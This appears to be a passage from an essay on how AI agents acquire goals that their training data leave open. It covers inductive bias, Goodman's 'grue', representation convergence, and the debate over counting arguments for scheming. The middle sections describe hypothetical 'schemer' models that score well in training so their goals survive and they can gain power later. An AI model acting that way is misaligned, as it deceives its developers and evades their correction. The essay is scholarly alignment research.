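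The evidence that goals are incidental is stronger. D'Amour and colleagues blame choices made for convenience, such as a step-size schedule that helps training run smoothly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call their agents' choice of colour grid arbitrary. It depended on the seed and on the decision to store pictures as red, green and blue grids, which nobody made in order to determine what an agent would pursue.

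A goal chosen by inductive bias can still be supported by reasons. When a judge applies an old law about carriages to cars, she goes beyond what the lawmakers settled, and another judge might have ruled differently. But she can still give reasons the lawmakers would have accepted. The CoinRun agent cannot give or accept reasons, so only its developers could give reasons for its goal. A language model can defend its goal, but the clerk models claimed to put rules before profit about equally often whether or not they did, so such a defence is weak evidence.

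### A value that nobody chose

D'Amour and colleagues' claim about "an arbitrarily chosen predictor" concerns a pipeline that is sensitive only to performance on the training distribution. No real pipeline is like that, because gradient descent, the architecture and earlier training all favour some of the models that fit the training data over others. D'Amour and colleagues also propose methods for constraining a pipeline towards the right inductive biases for each application, so they accept that a bias can be right or wrong for a purpose. They object that developers usually leave the bias unexamined, so that a model's behaviour in use depends on decisions that had nothing to do with that use.

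A more philosophical objection is that whatever selects the extension adds a value of its own. Suppose exactly two goals fit everything in training. The rewards then leave open one yes-or-no question about what the agent should pursue, yet the trained agent behaves as if it were settled. If eight goals fit, the rewards leave open three such questions. Neither the developers nor the data determined the answers, so on this view the training procedure did, and the agent acquired values that nobody chose.

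Inductive bias does add a value that the training data did not contain, but that is not always a fault. A developer who decides for the first time how her system should advise children also adds something that her earlier judgements did not contain. The difference is that she considered the case and can answer for her decision. Developers could also adopt an extension after training, by running the agent in new situations and keeping the extension only if they approve of what the agent does. They would then have chosen the value, though only for the situations they tested.

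### Goodman's emeralds

The charge is also weaker if every learner adds something in this way, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s. He defined a colour word, "grue", that applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

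Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on the vocabulary we start with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for that person "green" is the word that needs a date. Similarly, which weights were smallest for the greenhouse robot depended on the units in which the programmer had recorded the heater signal.

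Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so when the two conflict, people should go on using "green". Many philosophers find this unsatisfying, because a long record of use explains our habit without showing that it leads to true predictions. Goodman thought no deeper justification was available. He held that we justify rules of inference by fitting them to the particular inferences we accept, and that we also correct those inferences to fit the rules.

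If he is right, a goal isn't arbitrary just because inductive bias chose it, since the same is true of every concept a person has ever applied to a new case. It depends on whether the network's bias resembles ours. A network trained on human text and photographs might pick up many of our entrenched concepts. Some results fit this. The methods that train several readings became much better at finding one based on the bird rather than the background after the networks had learned to recognize ordinary photographs. The clerk model that had read only unrelated text favoured the cheapest crew, and seeking a low price is a far more entrenched aim than following an invented charter.

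That second result also shows a limit, because the researchers could equally have wanted the charter, and entrenchment would then have favoured the wrong goal. A bias shared with people can rule out "collect coins until next March, then avoid them". It helps less in choosing between the coin and the end of the level, since people often use both ideas.

### Do networks come to share our concepts?

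The optimistic argument depends on networks and people dividing up the world in similar ways. One reason to expect this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. A gas contains many molecules, but almost all of its effects on distant objects depend on a few summary properties, such as temperature and pressure. Any learner that has to predict those effects benefits from representing those properties. If most of the world is like this, very different learners should arrive at many of the same concepts, because the concepts reflect how the world is built.

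In a forum discussion, the machine learning researcher Belrose raised the possibility that learners trained on similar data might converge on similar concepts and values, much as unrelated species evolve similar organs.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues report that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances they assign between items become more similar. They suggest that networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. One of their measures uses a set of pictures with captions. For each picture, they list the ten other pictures that the vision model places nearest to it and the ten other captions that the language model places nearest to its caption. The measure is the average share of items that appear on both lists, with each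 picture matched to its caption. With 1,001 pictures, two unrelated models would share about 1 per cent by chance.

Later work has questioned both the measurement and its interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds the idea appealing, but notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with this nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), this challenge implies that some of the apparent agreement may come from larger models having more room for chance correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of text and images develop a similar structure, but rejects the Platonic reading because the reality that models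 supposedly converge on is a set of events with probabilities, not a representation, so representations cannot come to match it in the sense the hypothesis requires.

Even perfect convergence might leave a goal open. In Huh and colleagues' account, an ideal representation reflects how often events occur together, which they express as

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ).

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. If a coin appears in a scene exactly when the end of the level does, then P(coin) = P(end), and P(coin, x) = P(end, x) for any third event x. The coin and the end therefore have the same PMI with every event. A representation could capture these statistics perfectly without distinguishing the two, and any number of networks could share that representation.

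Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Belrose and Pope (2024) recount Jerry Fodor's example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*: a frog snaps at flies in a place where small black dots are usually flies. Snapping at dots would feed the frog as well as snapping at flies, so it is unclear which it is snapping at. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that covariance-based similarity measures cannot answer such questions, and that a stronger hypothesis would have to take into account how a system uses its representations in a task.

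Broad training data reduce this difficulty, because a model that has seen millions of photographs has seen coins without walls. But having separate concepts for the coin and the wall does not determine which one the model learns to pursue from the reward. A model's concepts can also differ from ours, as with the agents that found a yellow line through one colour grid.

Most of this evidence also compares networks with one another. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly, although their hypothesis implies that models should resemble brain activity more closely as they scale and improve. The comparison with brains is the relevant one for whether networks extend goals as people would, but it would still concern concepts more than goals. Shared concepts may even help an unwanted goal generalize further. *An Approach to Technical AGI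 Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that networks tend to learn robust high-level representations, and that goals defined in terms of these would generalize to longer time horizons.

### Counting the goals that fit

A simple counting argument for pessimism is that many goals fit the training data and few of them are intended, so training will probably produce an unintended one. This would follow if training picked at random from the goals that fit. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses an analogy to explain what is wrong with the crudest version of this argument. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but people can build cars because they do not arrange the parts at random. A counting argument therefore needs a reason to think that training's selection will be too weak to produce the intended goal.

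His own version concerns "schemers", AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode (one run of the task), and the model understands it is in training.

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It must value gold coins, or something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself.
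2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. A model that values paperclips, staples or happiness over all time might collect coins so that training leaves its goal alone and it can pursue that goal later.
3. So there are, in some sense, more schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he does not rely on it. Step 4 follows only if training is equally likely to produce each model that scores well, and schemers differ from other models in ways that could affect which models gradient descent finds. For example, they have to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate, which may reduce their performance. He compares the situation to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, we can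 infer little from the number of Chinese restaurants.

He also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large difference in the number of goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and one step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities. Training would then favour the rarer kind if its advantage were equivalent to more than about a hundred steps, and a large training run may take over a million. He made up the ratio, but selection is powerful enough that the point applies more generally.

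Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation.

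### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They take a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so an enormous number of functions answer all 992 examples correctly. A random one of these functions would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. Real networks do much better, so training does not pick at random from the functions that fit.

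Networks generalize even though bad solutions exist. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a network for failing on new data. The researchers found networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that did no better than guessing on new examples. These networks were often close in weight space to the good network that ordinary training finds.

They trace the problem with counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside depends on how the chord is drawn. It is a third if you pick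 the chord's two endpoints at random, a half if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there, and a quarter if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

Goals have the same problem. If the CoinRun agent could learn "coin" or "end of the level", counting each possibility equally gives the intended goal, "coin", a probability of one half. If we split "end of the level" into "touch the end wall", "keep moving right" and "get away from the start", that probability falls to a quarter, although nothing about the agent has changed. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of goals needs a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each region gets, and that "count" is a loose substitute.

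Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They apply the same objection to the hazy argument, since there also seem to be "lots of ways" to overfit. But disproving one use of a loose argument does not refute its other uses. Before the evidence came in, someone who knew nothing about how networks learn could reasonably have taken overfitting seriously. We have since learned that gradient descent avoids memorized answers, but whether the same bias also leads it to avoid unwanted goals is a separate question.

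### Counting something better than functions

Several critics replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights instead of functions, because some functions fill far more of the parameter space than others. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* imagined a network as a computer file of one megabyte, or about 8 million bits. If a table of the training answers takes up half the file, the other 4 million bits can be anything. If a general rule takes only a kilobyte, nearly all 8 million bits are free, so files containing the rule outnumber files containing the table by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 4 million. Counting weight settings therefore leads to the correct prediction that networks generalize.

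The repaired count might still predict unwanted goals. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes describes counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same thing. "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "the goal is" followed by whatever is in memory, and the shorter one leaves the content of the goal to chance. If a capable model would behave well in training whatever its long-term goal, training does nothing to correct that content. Byrnes adds that the CoinRun agents are far from capable of this kind of scheming, and he doubts that it describes current language models well.

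Byrnes's argument assumes that a network has something like a separate component for its goal, distinct from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope reject that picture, using the example of a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many surgical plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals, they argue, the system would choose plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. Someone who treated the classifier as the system's goal could therefore still predict its behaviour badly. The CoinRun agent, whose critic assigned high value to the wall while its policy ran through it, is a small real example. This weakens Byrnes's conclusion for present networks, though a future system might be built with a separate goal.

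The overfitting parody has a more important weakness as an argument about how goals extend. A held-out test measures whether a network gets new problems of the same kind right, such as new addition problems. An agent trying to reach the coin and an agent trying to reach the end both do perfectly on held-out levels, so the evidence against overfitting cannot favour either goal. Belrose and Pope also cite Miller and colleagues' finding that accuracy often carries over to shifted data, but accuracy did not carry over reliably to tumour images from a new hospital.

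They add that deep learning must be "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", because otherwise it would not be economically useful. Another commenter called this misleading. He argued that people have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalize from a given dataset, and that when it generalizes badly, they work out what the data lacked, collect more and try again. Success then reflects these corrections as well as the bias. This matters for goals because developers can correct only the failures they notice in time.

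Still, one experimental result supports Belrose and Pope. A reader of their essay pointed to the CoinRun agents that trained with a small share of moved coins. These agents could have learned any of an astronomical number of bizarre rules that fitted only those coins, but they mostly learned to go for coins. So the goals that agents might learn in practice seem to be a handful that people would recognize, and a few examples can decide between them. The defender of counting in that exchange replied that the unwanted goals still far outweighed the wanted ones on any reasonable weighting he could construct, but he did not show a calculation.

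A similar exchange followed *Counting arguments in AI safety*. A critic argued that almost any measure gives friendly goals a tiny share unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's writer replied that this was itself a counting argument. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal cleverer than a mouse would give it legs, he said, yet evolution often produces legs. He agreed that counts provide some evidence, but said they provide less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems.

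Belrose had already argued that "lots of ways to do X" has to mean that networks which do X have a high measure. That is an empirical claim, and testing it would settle such disputes. Researchers have measured something close to it in small agents by training many of them with different seeds, which samples from the distribution that training produces. The sampled maze agents' goals are far from uniformly distributed, and they don't reliably favour what a person would have wanted. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that such an experiment would be too expensive to repeat with the largest models. For those models, counting the goals that fit the rewards indicates how much is left to inductive bias, but not how probable any particular result is.

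Inductive bias can also do harm when the data specify the intended behaviour uniquely. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that human values may involve many special rules, edge cases and fine distinctions, so training can still favour a simpler pattern. This happened with the networks that preferred a simple cue that was right 95 per cent of the time. In the counting dispute, one side uses simplicity to explain why networks generalize and the other uses it to explain why they might pursue the wrong thing, and a preference for simplicity can have both effects.

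### A predictable preference without a reason

If bias is systematic, developers may be able to forecast how a goal will extend outside the training data, as Brown and Young did for their maze agents. But those agents also show that a predictable goal can still be arbitrary.

One agent learns to reach a red diamond and then a red cross, and another learns the same two goals in the opposite order. Both earn the same reward for reaching either object. Neither has to choose between the objects during training, so the rewards don't rank one above the other. The simplified calculation given earlier, which uses Brown and Young's fitted learning rates and ignores spillover between features, gives the values below. The last columns show what each agent is predicted to do in a maze that contains both objects.

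| Order of training | Value of red diamond | Value of red cross | Goes to diamond | Goes to cross | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, then cross | 1.65 | 1.44 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Cross, then diamond | 1.44 | 1.97 | 34% | 58% | 8% |

Each agent favours the object it encountered first, and more strongly when that object is the cross, because these networks learn crosses more easily. The figures are rough, but they agree with the order effects that Brown and Young observed. A developer could therefore predict the difference between the agents before running either one in the new maze.

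According to the forecast, the second agent prefers crosses because of the order of its training, but that order is not a reason to want crosses. Perhaps the developers trained on the cross first because those mazes were ready sooner. If so, the preference is open and incidental, and the developers could not justify it to someone who had wanted diamonds.

Suppose instead that the developers cared more about crosses and put the cross first to exploit this effect. The weights, the forecast and the behaviour would be the same, but the developers could now defend the preference. Brown and Young note that makers of language models already design some stages of training to shape the values a system will act on. In those stages, the order could be a decision of this kind.

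A developer who can forecast an extension can compare it with what she wants and change the training if they differ. From the forecast alone, she learns what the agent will pursue but not whether it should. If the choice between crosses and diamonds matters to no one, she may reasonably leave it to the order of training, or even to the random seed.
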